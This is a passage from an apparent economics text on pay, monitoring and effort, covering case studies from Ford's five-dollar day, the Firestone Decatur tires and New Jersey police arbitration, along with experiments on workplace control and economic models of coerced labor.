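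In October 1913, Ford raised pay by 15 percent and took away foremen's power to fire people at will. Turnover fell, but it seems to have risen sharply again by the end of the year. On January 5, 1914, the company announced that it would raise qualifying workers' minimum daily pay from about $2.34 to $5 and shorten the working day from nine hours to eight. It expected this to cost $10 million in the first year, about half of its forecast profit.

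Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, used company archives and contemporary reports to work out what happened next.

| | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnover in the year | 370% | 54% | 16% |
| Dismissals | 8,490 | 926 | 27 |
| Absent on October 6 | 10% | 2.5% | not known |
| Net income | $27.1 million | $31.8 million | $40.3 million |

Output per worker also rose, though estimates differ. According to a trade journalist, Ford made 15 percent more cars per day in 1914 with 14 percent fewer workers, or about a third more cars per worker. The company's personnel manager calculated that pay had risen 105 percent and labor costs only 35 percent, which implies that output per worker rose by half. Raff and Summers's estimates, which allow for the season and the existing upward trend, range from 40 to 70 percent. Henry Ford later called the raise "one of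 the finest cost cutting moves we ever made".

Not all of the gain came from the raise. Ford had introduced the moving assembly line for final assembly only three months earlier, and adjusting for a steady trend does not capture a sudden jump in technology. Detroit was also in a recession, which Raff estimates may explain up to half of the fall in turnover. There was no similar factory without the raise to use as a comparison.

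The data are more useful for judging how the raise could have worked. It probably did not work by attracting better recruits. People had lined up for jobs at Ford even at the old wage, and after the announcement 12,000 gathered at the plant in freezing weather. But Ford did not use this crowd to replace its staff with more skilled people. It preferred machine operators with nothing to unlearn, and it later refused to hire anyone who had not lived in Detroit for six months.

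Savings on training are too small to explain much of the raise. Raff and Summers put the cost of replacing a worker at about $30, and estimate that the drop in turnover, adjusted for the recession, saved about 16 cents per worker per day, or 6 percent of the $2.66 raise. Turnover also disrupted production in ways this figure leaves out, but the savings from less disruption would have to be many times larger than the savings on training to cover the raise.

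Fear of losing a good job fits the evidence best. Ford's new wage was about double what other factories paid for the same work. One foreman recalled that managers wanted twice as much work for twice the pay, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines". Under the efficiency-wage condition, a faster line makes the work harder, which raises the wage needed to keep people from shirking. But an assembly line also makes slackers easier to spot, which should have allowed Ford to pay less. Raff and Summers reply that one slow worker could now hold up many others, so preventing shirking was worth more to the company than before. Ford also increased the number of supervisors per worker.

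Raff later changed his mind about the efficiency-wage explanation. In *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (1988), he argues that the company shared its profits because it feared that workers would act together. On this account, the raise worked more by keeping peace with the workforce as a whole than by making each worker afraid of dismissal.

There is less evidence of gratitude. Company executives called the extra pay "profit sharing" to present it as a gift rather than something workers could expect, and workers wore their Ford badges proudly to dances. But according to SUNY Press's description of *The Five Dollar Day*, only half of the five dollars counted as wages. The other half counted as "profits", which a worker received only if he met the company's standards for efficiency and home life. Ford set up a Sociological Department, whose 150 inspectors visited workers'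 homes. A man could lose his share for heavy drinking, gambling, keeping an untidy home or failing to save, but he got it back in full if he complied within thirty days. Women and most men under 22 did not qualify.

This control extended well beyond the factory, and workers put up with it. By the personnel manager's account, 69 percent of the workforce qualified in the first six months and 87 percent after a year. The fall in turnover shows that most of them preferred the raise with inspections to leaving. But Ford introduced the two together and nobody got one without the other, so we can't tell from turnover whether the inspections did harm. Ford's workers also had less room to retaliate than the agents in Falk and Kosfeld's game, who could punish a controlling principal by giving less, at no risk. A man on Ford's line who resented the inspectors had little chance to slow down, and thousands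 of people wanted his job.

### Defective tires from Decatur

In August 2000, Firestone and Ford announced a recall of 14.4 million tires, many of them fitted to Ford Explorer SUVs. The tread could separate from the steel belts and cause a blowout. American safety regulators linked the tires under investigation to 271 deaths.

A large share of the failed tires came from a plant in Decatur, Illinois, which had gone through a bitter dispute. In January 1994, the plant's owner, Bridgestone/Firestone, demanded 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, 30 percent lower pay for new hires and shorter vacations for senior staff. The union contract expired in April, and workers went on strike in July. The company hired replacements and later declared them permanent. The union gave up the strike in May 1995, but the company took the strikers back only gradually, and the two sides did not sign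 a new contract until December 1996.

Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, compared tires made in Decatur from 1994 to 1996 with tires made there in other years and with tires of the same size from two other plants. The plant in Wilson, North Carolina, had no union. The one in Joliette, Quebec, had a six-month strike but no replacement workers, which are illegal there.

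After four years, tires that Decatur made during the dispute were at least 15 times more likely to have led to a claim for damage or injury than tires from the other plants. The gap was far smaller for tires made in other years. After adjusting for the age, number and type of tires, Krueger and Mas estimate that the dispute multiplied Decatur's claims by about 4.4. Complaints to the safety regulator show a similar pattern, as do complaints about other tire sizes.

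Drivers' reports can mislead, so the two economists also used Firestone's laboratory tests, in which a machine runs a tire faster and faster until it bursts. Decatur's tires from the dispute years lasted about 17 miles less than expected from the other results. They all still passed the standard for their speed rating.

The month of manufacture provides the best evidence on the cause.

| Tires made in | Who built them | Complaint rate |
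|---|---|---|
| First half of 1994 | Union members, while the company demanded concessions | High |
| Second half of 1994 and early 1995 | Replacement workers, managers and union members who crossed the picket line | Fairly low |
| Late 1995 to mid-1996 | Replacement workers and returning strikers, side by side | Highest |
| After 1996 | Workforce under the new contract | Close to other plants |

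Quality was worst after more of the experienced workers had returned, rather than when the replacements first took over, which suggests that untrained replacements were not the main problem. By 1996, according to NBER's *Labor Dispute Caused Poor Quality Products*, returned strikers made up most of Decatur's workforce. Fatigue from the long rotating shifts cannot explain the first peak in quality problems, which came before the company introduced those shifts during the strike.

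The design of the Explorer, the low tire pressure that Ford recommended or the design of the tire might explain why the tires failed at all, but not why those from one plant failed more often in certain years. Some experts suspected Decatur's production methods or old rubber, but the methods or materials would have had to get worse around 1994 and recover after 1996, and nobody has identified such a change. Another possibility is heat, which makes tires fail sooner. In 1995 Ford opened a factory in St. Louis that sent many Explorers to the hot Southwest, and Decatur probably supplied its tires. But the excess failures began before that factory opened, and they also appear in replacement tires.

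Ill will remains the most plausible cause, but how it led to bad tires is less clear. Workers could choose how carefully to wrap the steel belts and what condition of rubber to use, and some may have taken less care on purpose. But people who despise each other may also fail to pass on warnings or correct mistakes, and the plant may have become less strict about scrapping bad tires. Krueger and Mas do not claim to have found sabotage. A union account says that supervisors harassed returning strikers and fired them for small infractions. If that is accurate, the plant made bad tires even though the returning strikers had much to fear.

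Krueger and Mas studied a single dispute, which they noticed only because the tires were already notorious. They warn against applying the result to other industries.

### Police who lost in arbitration

Pay disputes involving New Jersey police offer a larger and cleaner comparison. The police could not legally strike, so when a union and a city failed to agree on pay, an arbitrator had to choose one side's final offer. *Pay, Reference Points, and Police Performance* (Mas, 2006) covers 383 of these cases from 1978 to 1995. The cities won about a third of them.

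Cities where the police won can be compared with cities where they lost because the outcome is hard to predict. Each side has a reason to make an offer that the arbitrator might find reasonable, so neither a busy police force nor a lazy one should have an advantage. Before the rulings, the two groups of cities had similar crime rates, and the share of crimes they solved was similar and changing in a similar way.

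Mas measured effort by clearances, or crimes the police solve by making an arrest. In the year after a ruling, monthly clearances per 100,000 residents rose by 5.0 in cities where the police had won and fell by 6.8 where they had lost. After adjusting for statewide changes and city size, Mas estimates the gap at 15.7, or 12 percent of the average. Clearances of murders and rapes hardly changed. The difference came from assaults, robberies and property crimes, where officers probably have more discretion.

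The evidence on crime is weaker. Crime reports rose by about 5.5 percent after the police lost a pay dispute, but the difference from cities where they won was small enough to be chance. In 40 cases for which Mas had court records, people arrested after a police win were more likely to go to prison than those arrested after a loss, even for the same charges. Conviction rates did not differ, so winning officers were not arresting more innocent people. Mas suggests that losing officers may have given prosecutors less evidence.

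Better recruits cannot explain these results, because the forces did not change in size and few officers leave in any year. Fear of losing a good job cannot explain them either. The two offers differed by only about 1.5 percentage points of salary on average, and officers who lost still got a raise, so their jobs were worth almost as much as those of officers who won.

The size of the raise had no clear effect on clearances, which is also evidence against the idea that officers simply work harder out of gratitude for higher pay. Clearances depended on how far the raise fell short of the union's demand. For each percentage point of shortfall, officers cleared about 10 fewer crimes a month per 100,000 residents. Mas also estimated how likely each union had been to win, and found that unexpected losses hurt performance more. Among officers whose unions won, beating expectations by a wider margin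 brought no extra effort. Workers in the short experiments with pay cuts had also received less than they expected, but these officers did less work after a raise.

This looks like retaliation or disappointment on the losing side, and it is hard to tell which from arrest records. Goodwill on the winning side may have added to the gap. Every case ended in a win or a loss, so Mas cannot tell how clearances would have changed without either. He estimates a gap of about 13 clearances between winning and losing when the two offers are almost identical, which suggests that officers resented losing itself as well as the lower pay.

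In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, agents did not give less when an outside rule imposed the minimum. The New Jersey arbitrator was also an outsider, but when the police lost, he awarded the city's offer, so officers could still blame their employer.

### Long relationships and output that is hard to check

The raise in Gneezy and List's library experiment lost most of its effect within hours, while the police reaction took several months to appear in the figures and lasted about a year. Mas suggests that officers may keep resentment alive by discussing a defeat with one another, which people who work alone for one afternoon cannot do. A student with a one-time job also risks almost nothing by shirking, so short experiments leave out the fear of dismissal that probably explained much of the effect at Ford.

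In real jobs, too, employers cannot see all of the effort that workers make. Ford could set the speed of its line and easily notice anyone who fell behind, but a police chief can count only the arrests that officers make, not the ones they choose not to make. A badly built tire looks like a good one for years, and failures of Firestone's tires peaked when they were about five years old. According to testimony to Congress, Firestone did not closely monitor claims for safety problems until July 2000. An employer that cannot see effort fall can cut wages, see that production continues and believe that the cut did no harm.

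Much of the harm from a pay dispute may also fall on people outside the dispute. Krueger and Mas estimate that the excess defects from the Decatur dispute killed about 46 people. They suggest that governments could require more safety inspections of products made during a strike, so that someone other than the employer checks the work.

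## Monitoring in real jobs

The Decatur workers and the New Jersey police were reacting to pay and contracts more than to supervision. Some economists have studied supervision directly by working with employers that changed how closely they checked their staff. Others have hired people for short jobs and checked only some of them. Monitoring mostly improved the part of the job that the employer checked, but some workers did worse on the rest.

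### False pledges at call centers

A telephone fundraising company paid its callers more when more people agreed to donate, so callers could gain by reporting false pledges. To discourage this, the company phoned some of the supposed donors. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) reports an experiment that used these audits. The company kept checking enough pledges to know how often callers cheated, but varied how many of the false ones it reported to its call centers. Where it reported few, callers had reason to think they were now less likely to get caught.

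The economists wanted to test the standard theory, which they call the "rational cheater" model. Let g be the extra pay for a false pledge, q the chance that an audit exposes it and L what the caller then loses. Cheating pays when

(1 − q)g > qL

Suppose g is $1 and L is $19. If the company audits 10 percent of pledges, a false pledge costs the caller $1 on average. If it audits 2 percent, a false pledge earns the caller 60 cents on average. The break-even rate is 5 percent. If every caller were a rational cheater, they would make many false pledges below that rate and none above it.

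Many callers cheated more when auditing seemed to loosen, as the model predicts. Many others did not respond, although cheating had become more profitable for them too. The callers who cheated more tended to think the company treated its employees badly.

Nagin and colleagues could vary the audits but not the callers' opinions of their employer, so the link between those opinions and cheating is harder to interpret. Bad treatment may make people willing to cheat, but people who cheat may also look for reasons to think their employer deserves it. If the first explanation is right, good treatment can partly replace monitoring. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, an employer can also monitor less if it pays more, but that is because workers are afraid of losing a good job. A caller who thinks well of the company may not want to cheat it even when there is nothing to fear.

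The experiment provides little support for the idea that monitoring itself provokes dishonesty. If the audits had offended many callers, those callers should have cheated less when audits seemed less frequent. However, the company did not announce that it was relaxing its checks, so callers had no act of trust to reward.

### Restaurants and village schools

Monitoring worked well in two cases where the employer could check something close to what it wanted. In 2015, Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee reported on 392 restaurants whose owners had installed software that searches sales records for signs of theft by staff. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that did not yet. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing employees changed their behavior rather than being replaced by new ones.

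The rise in sales is hard to reconcile with hidden costs of control, since theft alerts do not force waiters to sell more desserts. Waiters who could no longer steal may have tried to earn more in tips. They may also have thought that managers were watching everything more closely. The owners decided when to install the software, so other improvements made at the same time could explain part of the gain.

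Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan studied single-teacher schools run by a charity in rural Rajasthan, India, where many teachers were often absent. At about half of the schools, chosen at random, a pupil photographed the teacher and class at the start and end of each day with a camera that recorded the time. Teachers at these schools earned 1,000 rupees a month for 20 days of work, plus or minus 50 rupees for each day above or below that, but never less than 500. Teachers at the other schools earned a fixed 1,000 rupees a month. Absence was 21 percent at the schools with cameras and 42 percent at the others, and after a year pupils at the schools with cameras scored higher on tests.

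The pay formula helps separate the effect of the money from that of the camera. Once a teacher had missed so many days that she would get 500 rupees regardless, further absences that month did not reduce her pay. Such teachers came less often at the end of the month and more often when the next month began, although the camera was there throughout. So the photographs worked largely because pay depended on them. Teachers with cameras were as likely to be teaching when at school as those without, so they do not seem to have made up for the extra days by working less.

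Amadou Boly also found, in laboratory and field experiments published in 2011, that monitoring raised performance on a job with a single measure of output. Such a job gives workers few ways to retaliate without the employer noticing.

### A check that workers could evade

To isolate the harm that control can do, the economists Holger Herz and Christian Zihlmann chose a check that could hardly discipline anyone. In 2018 and 2020, they hired 693 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post short paid tasks. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Each marked 20 photographs of lacrosse matches as readable or unreadable and typed in five details from the readable ones. They earned $1 for about seven minutes of work, whatever its quality.

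The two economists then offered everyone a second set of 20 photographs. About half the workers, chosen at random, learned that they would receive nothing if they marked more than 8 of the 20 as unreadable, and that a computer would check this. Only two were unreadable. But a worker who wanted to shirk could mark every photograph as readable and type in nonsense, because pay did not depend on what the worker typed.

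Workers without the limit got 0.8 fewer photographs right on the second set than on the first, and those with it got 1.5 fewer. The limit therefore reduced output by 0.7 photographs per worker, or 5.5 percent.

The limit reduced the number of photographs that workers wrongly skipped by about 0.3 per worker, but the controlled workers also made about one more error each on the step that wasn't checked. The loss was larger than the gain, and an employer who looked only at skipped photographs would have missed it.

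Some of the extra errors may have nothing to do with resentment. The controlled workers skipped 0.3 fewer photographs, and they will have got some of these hard ones wrong. This can explain at most 0.3 of the one extra error. The other 0.7 must be photographs that they would otherwise have got right.

Most of the loss came from people who had worked carefully before the limit. Herz and Zihlmann divided the workers by how long they had spent on the first set, when nobody was checking. Control cut output by 8.7 percent among the slower half and made no clear difference among the faster half. Time is an imperfect measure of motivation, since some people are just slow, but workers who had reopened the instructions during the first set also reacted more strongly to control than the rest (9.6 percent against 4.2). Similarly, in the Zurich game, the agents who gave less under control were those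 who had been most generous without it.

### Difficult tasks

Herz and Zihlmann also sorted the 18 readable photographs into thirds, once by how many workers got them right and once by how long workers took on them. The table shows how many fewer photographs controlled workers got right in each third, with the percentage loss in brackets.

| Third of the photographs | Sorted by difficulty | Sorted by time needed |
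|---|---|---|
| Easiest or quickest | No clear loss | 0.16 (3.0%) |
| Middle | 0.30 (8.3%) | 0.22 (7.2%) |
| Hardest or slowest | 0.26 (20.5%) | 0.29 (12.7%) |

The percentage losses rise steeply with difficulty, partly because workers got so few of the hardest photographs right that a loss of 0.26 photographs is a fifth of the total. In absolute terms, the controlled workers lost about as many photographs in the middle third as in the hardest. The loss does rise steadily when the photographs are sorted by time.

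Whether this matters depends on what the hard tasks are worth. If an employer values every photograph equally, the hardest third accounts for less than half of the loss. If each photograph in that third is worth five times as much as each of the others, the hardest third accounts for most of the loss. In many jobs the difficult cases are the valuable ones, such as the unusual payments that a clerk ought to query.

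Typing in nonsense saves the most time on hard photographs, so a resentful worker and a calculating one would both cut back there first. But the calculating worker could have done the same before the limit, when pay was equally certain, so the limit must have changed how much some workers cared about doing the job well.

Other evidence on task difficulty is less direct. Kalischko and Riedl reviewed research on electronic monitoring since the 1980s and linked difficult tasks and intense monitoring to lower performance, and feedback to higher performance. In an experiment Rattini published in 2023, people with high cognitive ability reacted more negatively than others to restrictions on when and how long they worked.

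### Good work, returned late

Herz and Zihlmann's workers could evade the check without leaving their desks, whereas the job in Belot and Schröder's *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* (2013) offered several quite different ways to let an employer down. Belot and Schröder hired 91 students and gave each of them four boxes holding 780 euro coins, worth €114.70 in all, to take home overnight. The students had to list the value and country of origin of every coin and bring everything back the next afternoon at a time they chose. They could work carelessly, come back late or steal coins.

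All the students could earn €20. Some faced no check. Others knew that Belot and Schröder would check one of the four boxes and deduct €1 if it contained more than ten mistakes. In the strict version, they would deduct €15 for more than two mistakes. Nobody checked punctuality or threatened a penalty for lateness.

| | No monitoring | Lax check, €1 at stake | Strict check, €15 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
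| Students | 30 | 30 | 31 |
| Average number of mistakes | 10.2 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Average delay in minutes | 0.8 | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Average reported working time in minutes | 112 | 113 | 124 |
| Students who stole coins | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The lax check did not improve quality, while the strict one reduced mistakes by about a third. That reduction could easily be due to chance, because the number of mistakes varied widely between students. A simple comparison of the averages gives a difference of 3.3 mistakes, with a standard error of about 3.6. Belot and Schröder's own test shows a clear effect, but it assumes much less variation between students than there was.

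The evidence on punctuality is stronger. Under either check, students were about 35 percentage points more likely to return late. More careful work does not seem to explain this, because students under the lax check were just as likely to be late even though they did not work longer or make fewer mistakes.

Belot and Schröder conclude that the students were punishing distrust in the way that was least risky for them. Careless work could cost them money, and theft is a crime, but they could be late without penalty. The size of the penalty for careless work made little difference to how many were late, which suggests that the students objected to the check itself rather than to the amount they might lose. Theories in which workers infer from control that the job is hard or that others shirk fit less well, because both predict worse work under the check.

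Some of the lateness may be due to inconvenience, which would affect even students who didn't mind being checked. The monitored students had to come back another day for the rest of their pay, while the others got all €20 at once. The delays also averaged only a few minutes, so an employer with patient staff might accept them in exchange for a third fewer mistakes.

Theft did not change. Nine students took coins, usually rare ones that collectors would pay extra for, and the total loss in face value was €1.53. With only three thieves in each group, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

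Workers can also hide from monitoring. In Michel Anteby and Curtis Chan's 2018 study of American airport security screeners, employees tried to stay out of their managers' sight, and the managers took this as a reason to watch them more closely. This is a workplace version of the self-fulfilling distrust that Falk and Kosfeld described, although interviews cannot measure how much it reduced the screeners' work.

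### New and familiar monitoring

Herz and Zihlmann imposed their limit on people who had just done the same job without it. They warn that the result may not apply to workers who join a company that already monitors everyone. Workers who meet a new rule in the middle of a job may well take it as a sign of distrust. In Nagin and colleagues' call centers, the audits were already routine. Control also did less harm in the Mannheim laboratory when people expected it.

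However, monitoring does not seem to have to be new to backfire. The students in Belot and Schröder's study learned about the check when they collected the coins, before they had done any work, and still came back late more often. They may have compared the job with other student jobs, where nobody counts mistakes.

Monitoring can also affect who works at a company. Research by Liang and colleagues suggests that some workers would give up pay to avoid monitoring. If those workers leave or never apply, the people who remain at a closely monitored company will mind it less. A study of that company could correctly find no harm from monitoring, even though the same system could do a lot of harm in an office that has never had one. The company might also not notice that good applicants had gone elsewhere.

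It is hard to say how quickly employees stop resenting new monitoring. Herz and Zihlmann's workers spent about 15 minutes on their job and Belot and Schröder's students had a day, which is too short to see whether resentment fades. The camera experiment in Rajasthan ran for more than two years, but most teachers lost pay if they stayed away, so we can learn little about resentment from their attendance. Reactions to pay lasted from a few hours in Gneezy and List's library experiment to about a year among the New Jersey police.

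Frey expected monitoring to do more harm where principal and agent know each other, and Dickinson and Villeval found this in the laboratory. Herz and Zihlmann's result does not fit the prediction neatly, since control backfired on a website where employers and workers never meet. It probably backfired because Herz and Zihlmann had removed nearly all of control's disciplining effect, so even a mild negative reaction from workers was enough to make the total effect negative.

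### Averages across many workplaces

Employers increasingly monitor workers with software that records calls, clicks or location. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 233 estimates from 70 samples of how electronic monitoring relates to job satisfaction, stress, performance and harmful behavior at work. According to Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, this meta-analysis and two others found more stress among monitored workers but no consistent gain in performance.

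An average effect near zero can result from large effects in both directions. If monitoring raises output by 10 percent in half of workplaces and lowers it by 10 percent in the other half, the average effect is zero even though output changes in every workplace. The studies behind these averages also tend to follow workers for only a short time, and many compare monitored with unmonitored workers without assigning them at random. Employers may install monitoring where work is already poor, which would make monitoring look less effective than it is.

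How employers monitor workers seems to matter. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, by Ravid, White and colleagues, found that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring without a stated purpose was not associated with better performance. These results fit Schnedler and Vadovic's finding that agents mind control less when the principal has a good reason for it. But here too the studies mostly compare different employers, and those that explain their monitoring may also treat their staff better in other ways.

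One study of call centers is more favorable to monitoring. In *The Invisible Eye*, Devasheesh Bhave reports that employees had better call quality when they were assessed electronically more often. Call quality was what the company assessed, and it is closer to what customers want than the number of calls. The study does not show whether anything unassessed got worse.

### Control by a person or by an algorithm

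If workers react to distrust, they should react less when software decides whether to control them, because software cannot distrust anyone. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling tested this online with 244 pairs of participants, nearly all students. Each pair had a principal and an agent. In each round, the agent had 90 seconds to drag 50 on-screen sliders to their exact midpoints. The agent and the principal each earned 12 points for every slider the agent placed correctly.

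Control meant a minimum number of sliders, below which the agent earned nothing. The minimum was 4, 13 or 26, depending on the treatment. In half of the experiment the principal decided whether to impose it. In the other half an algorithm decided, and the participants did not know that it chose at random. Each pair stayed together for five rounds.

Control made no detectable difference in the first round, the comparison the two economists had planned in advance, but it did over all five rounds. The table compares the number of sliders placed per round with the number placed by agents whose human principal had left them uncontrolled, after adjusting for age, sex and round. Agents placed about 28 sliders per round on average.

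| Who decided | Agent not controlled | Agent controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Human principal | 0 | +2.4 |
| Algorithm | +2.1 | +2.3 |

Control by a person raised performance and control by an algorithm did not, though the difference between the two effects is only marginally significant. Controlled agents performed equally well under both. The difference arose because agents whose human principal chose not to control them performed worst. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents rewarded trust, and it contradicts the finding by Burdin and colleagues that workers make more effort when a principal, rather than a third party, decides against control.

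It may be due to chance or to the game's design. Human principals chose whom to control, and after the first round they could use earlier results to decide, while the algorithm could not. Agents also received a piece rate, which gave them a reason to place every slider they could, so they had less voluntary effort to withdraw than agents in the Zurich game. The size of the minimum made no clear difference either. That is odd if the agents were responding to the threat of earning nothing, because almost anyone could reach 4 and many could not reach 26.

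After the five rounds, each agent could send some of 100 points to the same principal, who received three times the amount and could return any of it. Agents who had experienced control were less likely to send anything, whether a person or the algorithm had imposed it. But only 23 of the 240 agents in this analysis sent nothing, and the amounts sent did not differ clearly. If the effect is real, using an algorithm to impose control does not protect an employer from losing workers' trust, even though agents rated control by a person more negatively.

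Strobel reported a related laboratory result in 2025. Participants chose more effort when a human manager set the threshold for a bonus than when an automated process did. Their effort was a number they chose rather than actual work, and they met their manager only once.

Software in a real company is also less neutral than a random algorithm, because somebody bought it and decided what it should count. A warehouse worker can blame the manager for that decision, just as agents in Zurich blamed the principal for the minimum. In a recent survey by Chen and Chen, people who work through online platforms felt that the platform did not care about them, which weakened their trust in it. But they also valued the flexible hours and not having a human manager who might interfere.

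## Why workers who cannot leave may respond differently

The Zurich students, Ford's assembly workers and the New Jersey police could all quit, but many prisoners cannot. According to *The Unethical Use of Captive Labor in U.S. Prisons* (2024), by the American advocacy group CLASP, about 800,000 people work in the country's prisons, and more than three quarters of survey respondents said they could face punishment for refusing to work. In economists' models of such labor, a principal can use threats instead of pay to get effort. Economists have said much less about whether unfree workers also reduce their effort when they are controlled.

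### Punishment in place of pay

In the efficiency-wage condition, a free worker whom the employer catches shirking loses the wage and falls back on b. A worker who cannot quit has nothing to fall back on. She can lose a reward r, such as extra food, and she can suffer a punishment P, which stands for the harm to her in the same units as the reward. If she works, she ends up with r − e. If she shirks, she keeps r with probability 1 − q and suffers P with probability q. Working is therefore at least as good as shirking when

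r − e ≥ (1 − q)r − qP

which simplifies to

q(r + P) ≥ e.

With e at 10 and q at 0.5, r and P must add up to at least 20. A reward of 20 with no punishment is enough, and so is a punishment of 20 with no reward. The worker makes the same effort either way, but after subtracting the burden of the work, she is 10 better off with the reward and 10 worse off under the threat of punishment.

Punishing workers costs a principal less than rewarding them if he doesn't care how much they suffer. He has to hand over a reward every time someone works, but he carries out a threat only when he catches someone shirking. He also doesn't need to make the job attractive to workers, because they can't leave. In the earlier example, the employer had to pay a free clerk with a fallback of 50 a wage of 60, even if it caught every shirker.

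Neither reward nor punishment works well if the principal rarely notices shirking. If he catches one shirker in ten, the reward r and the punishment P must add up to 100, and if he catches none, no amount is enough. He can't raise P without limit, because hunger and injuries leave people less able to work.

Mistakes cause a similar problem. Suppose the principal also punishes a share f of the people who did work, and withholds their reward. The condition becomes

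(q − f)(r + P) ≥ e

so if q is 0.5 and f is 0.3, r and P must add up to 50 instead of 20. The principal then punishes three in ten workers even when all of them are working. If he punishes workers and shirkers equally often, nobody has a reason to work.

Some plantation owners organized work so that shirking was easy to see. According to the National Humanities Center, under this system, called gang labor, they split cultivation into simple tasks, and field hands worked in lockstep under an overseer or driver who carried a whip. Gang labor was perhaps first closely linked with sugar growing in Barbados, though historians disagree about when it first appeared there.

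The threat of forced labor can also hold down the pay of people outside the camps. Miller and Smith (2015), in *In the shadow of the Gulag*, adapt Shapiro and Stiglitz's model to the Soviet Union under Stalin, with a labor camp in place of unemployment as the penalty for shirking. In their simplest version, prisoners never get out, and the lowest wage that prevents shirking is

w = z + e + de/q

where z is a prisoner's welfare (the value of the rations minus the burden of hard labor) and d is the rate at which workers discount the future. With z at 0, e at 10, d at 0.05 and q at 0.5, the wage must be 11. If harsher camps lower z to −5, a wage of 6 is enough, which doesn't even cover the burden of the work.

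The necessary wage also depends on detection. With z at 0, it rises from 11 to 20 when q falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Miller and Smith think this helps explain a reversal in Soviet policy. The First Five Year Plan began with attacks on managers and specialists, who monitored the workers, but by 1932 Stalin was restoring their authority. Miller and Smith attribute the size of the camps to Stalin's political insecurity rather than to labor discipline.

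### Pain for effort, rewards for care

In the condition for captives, a unit of punishment motivates exactly as much as a unit of reward. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea (1984) argued in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* that this depends on the work. He distinguished effort-intensive work, such as digging, from care-intensive work, which depends on attention. Pain incentives and close supervision suit effort-intensive work. It is hard to make people careful by threatening to hurt them, so a principal who needs care does better with ordinary rewards.

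The condition can accommodate this if fear makes the work harder. Suppose that each unit of threatened punishment adds k to the cost of effort. Without any reward, the worker makes the effort when

qP ≥ e + kP, or P ≥ e/(q − k).

In a quarry, an overseer might catch half of all shirkers (q = 0.5), and fear might hardly affect the digging (k = 0.1). A threat of 25 is then enough to prevent shirking. In a jeweler's workshop, carelessness is harder to spot (q = 0.2) and fear does more damage to the work because hands tremble (k = 0.3). No threat is enough there, because making it harsher adds more to the burden of the work than to the expected punishment. A reward of 50 would still be enough. Frey's crowding-out also entered the efficiency-wage condition as a rise in e, but he had resentment in mind rather than fear.

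Fenoaltea uses the distinction to explain how owners in antiquity and the Americas treated enslaved people in different kinds of work, and when they freed them. An owner can offer freedom as a very large r that costs him nothing until he grants it. Fenoaltea also applies the argument to free workers, for example to an employer's choice between bonuses and penalties.

The pattern Fenoaltea describes may have other causes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, point out that his examples of careful work tend to be skilled work. Some galleys, for instance, had free crews because a technically better arrangement of the oars needed skilled rowers. They suggest that coerced workers avoid acquiring such skills because their employers would then coerce them more. Walter Scheidel's chapter *The comparative economics of slavery in the Greco-Roman world* treats the type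 of task as only one of several reasons for using slaves, along with incentives, social values and the demands on free citizens. Roman owners had many skilled slaves, which is compatible with Fenoaltea's argument only if rewards were those slaves' main motivation. Freedom may have been one such reward, since owners freed many of them.

### Workers with poor alternatives

Employers have also beaten people who had, at least formally, agreed to work for them. In *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, Chwe (1990) tries to explain why an employer would threaten pain instead of simply paying. In his model, a worker accepts a contract if it is at least as good as her best alternative, which the employer cannot change. He concludes that employers inflict pain on workers whose alternatives are bad.

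In a simplified example, the worker's best alternative is worth b, and once she accepts the job she cannot leave before the employer punishes her. She accepts only if r − e is at least b, so with e at 10 the employer must pay at least b + 10. With q at 0.5, r and P must again add up to 20.

| Value of the best alternative | Pay needed to attract the worker | Threat needed to make her work |
|---|---|---|
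| 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −10 | 0 | 20 |

An employer who has to pay 20 to attract a worker can discipline her just by withholding the pay. Someone whose alternative is hunger will work for very little, so she has little pay to lose, and the employer also uses threats. Everyone works in this example, so the employer never carries out the threat. In Chwe's model, luck also affects the result, so the employer sometimes hurts people who did their best.

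Chwe applies the theory to the industrial revolution, when employers beat child laborers but not adults. Adults presumably found it easier to get other work.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky object that Chwe's model treats the worker's bad alternatives as given, although people who coerce others usually create those alternatives. Chwe writes that forcing people to work means making their alternatives worse, but he doesn't let the employer in his model do so. As a result, in the model even a whipped worker expects to do at least as well as she would elsewhere, and coercion typically makes the economy more efficient. That may fit a hungry family sending a child to a mill, but it does not fit the capture and sale of people who had been living freely.

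Chwe also discusses the dangers of modeling such behavior as rational choice. Even if a whipping could have been profitable, the overseer may have had other reasons for it, such as anger or a wish to dominate.

### Making the alternatives worse

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer can spend money on what they call "guns", which include armed guards, confiscated identity papers and influence over the courts. The worker can still refuse the job and run away, but she suffers harm g if she does, so refusing is worth b − g to her. The model also assumes that she has no wealth, that punishing her costs the employer nothing, and that neither side minds risk.

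Let a be the probability that the work succeeds, which rises with the worker's effort. The employer pays her after a success and punishes her after a failure, and the gap between the two motivates her. If the employer raises g by 1, refusing becomes less attractive, so he can cut the pay for success by 1 and make the punishment for failure worse by 1 without changing the gap. The worker loses 1 whatever happens, while the employer saves 1 only when the work succeeds, so he saves a on average.

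An employer whose workers succeed 80 percent of the time thus gains 0.8 from each unit of coercion, and one whose workers succeed half of the time gains 0.5. Coercion is worth more to employers who demand more effort, and it also makes effort cheaper to demand, so it raises effort in the model. This is also why employers coerce a worker less when she has better alternatives, and why she is worse off with a more productive employer, who coerces her more.

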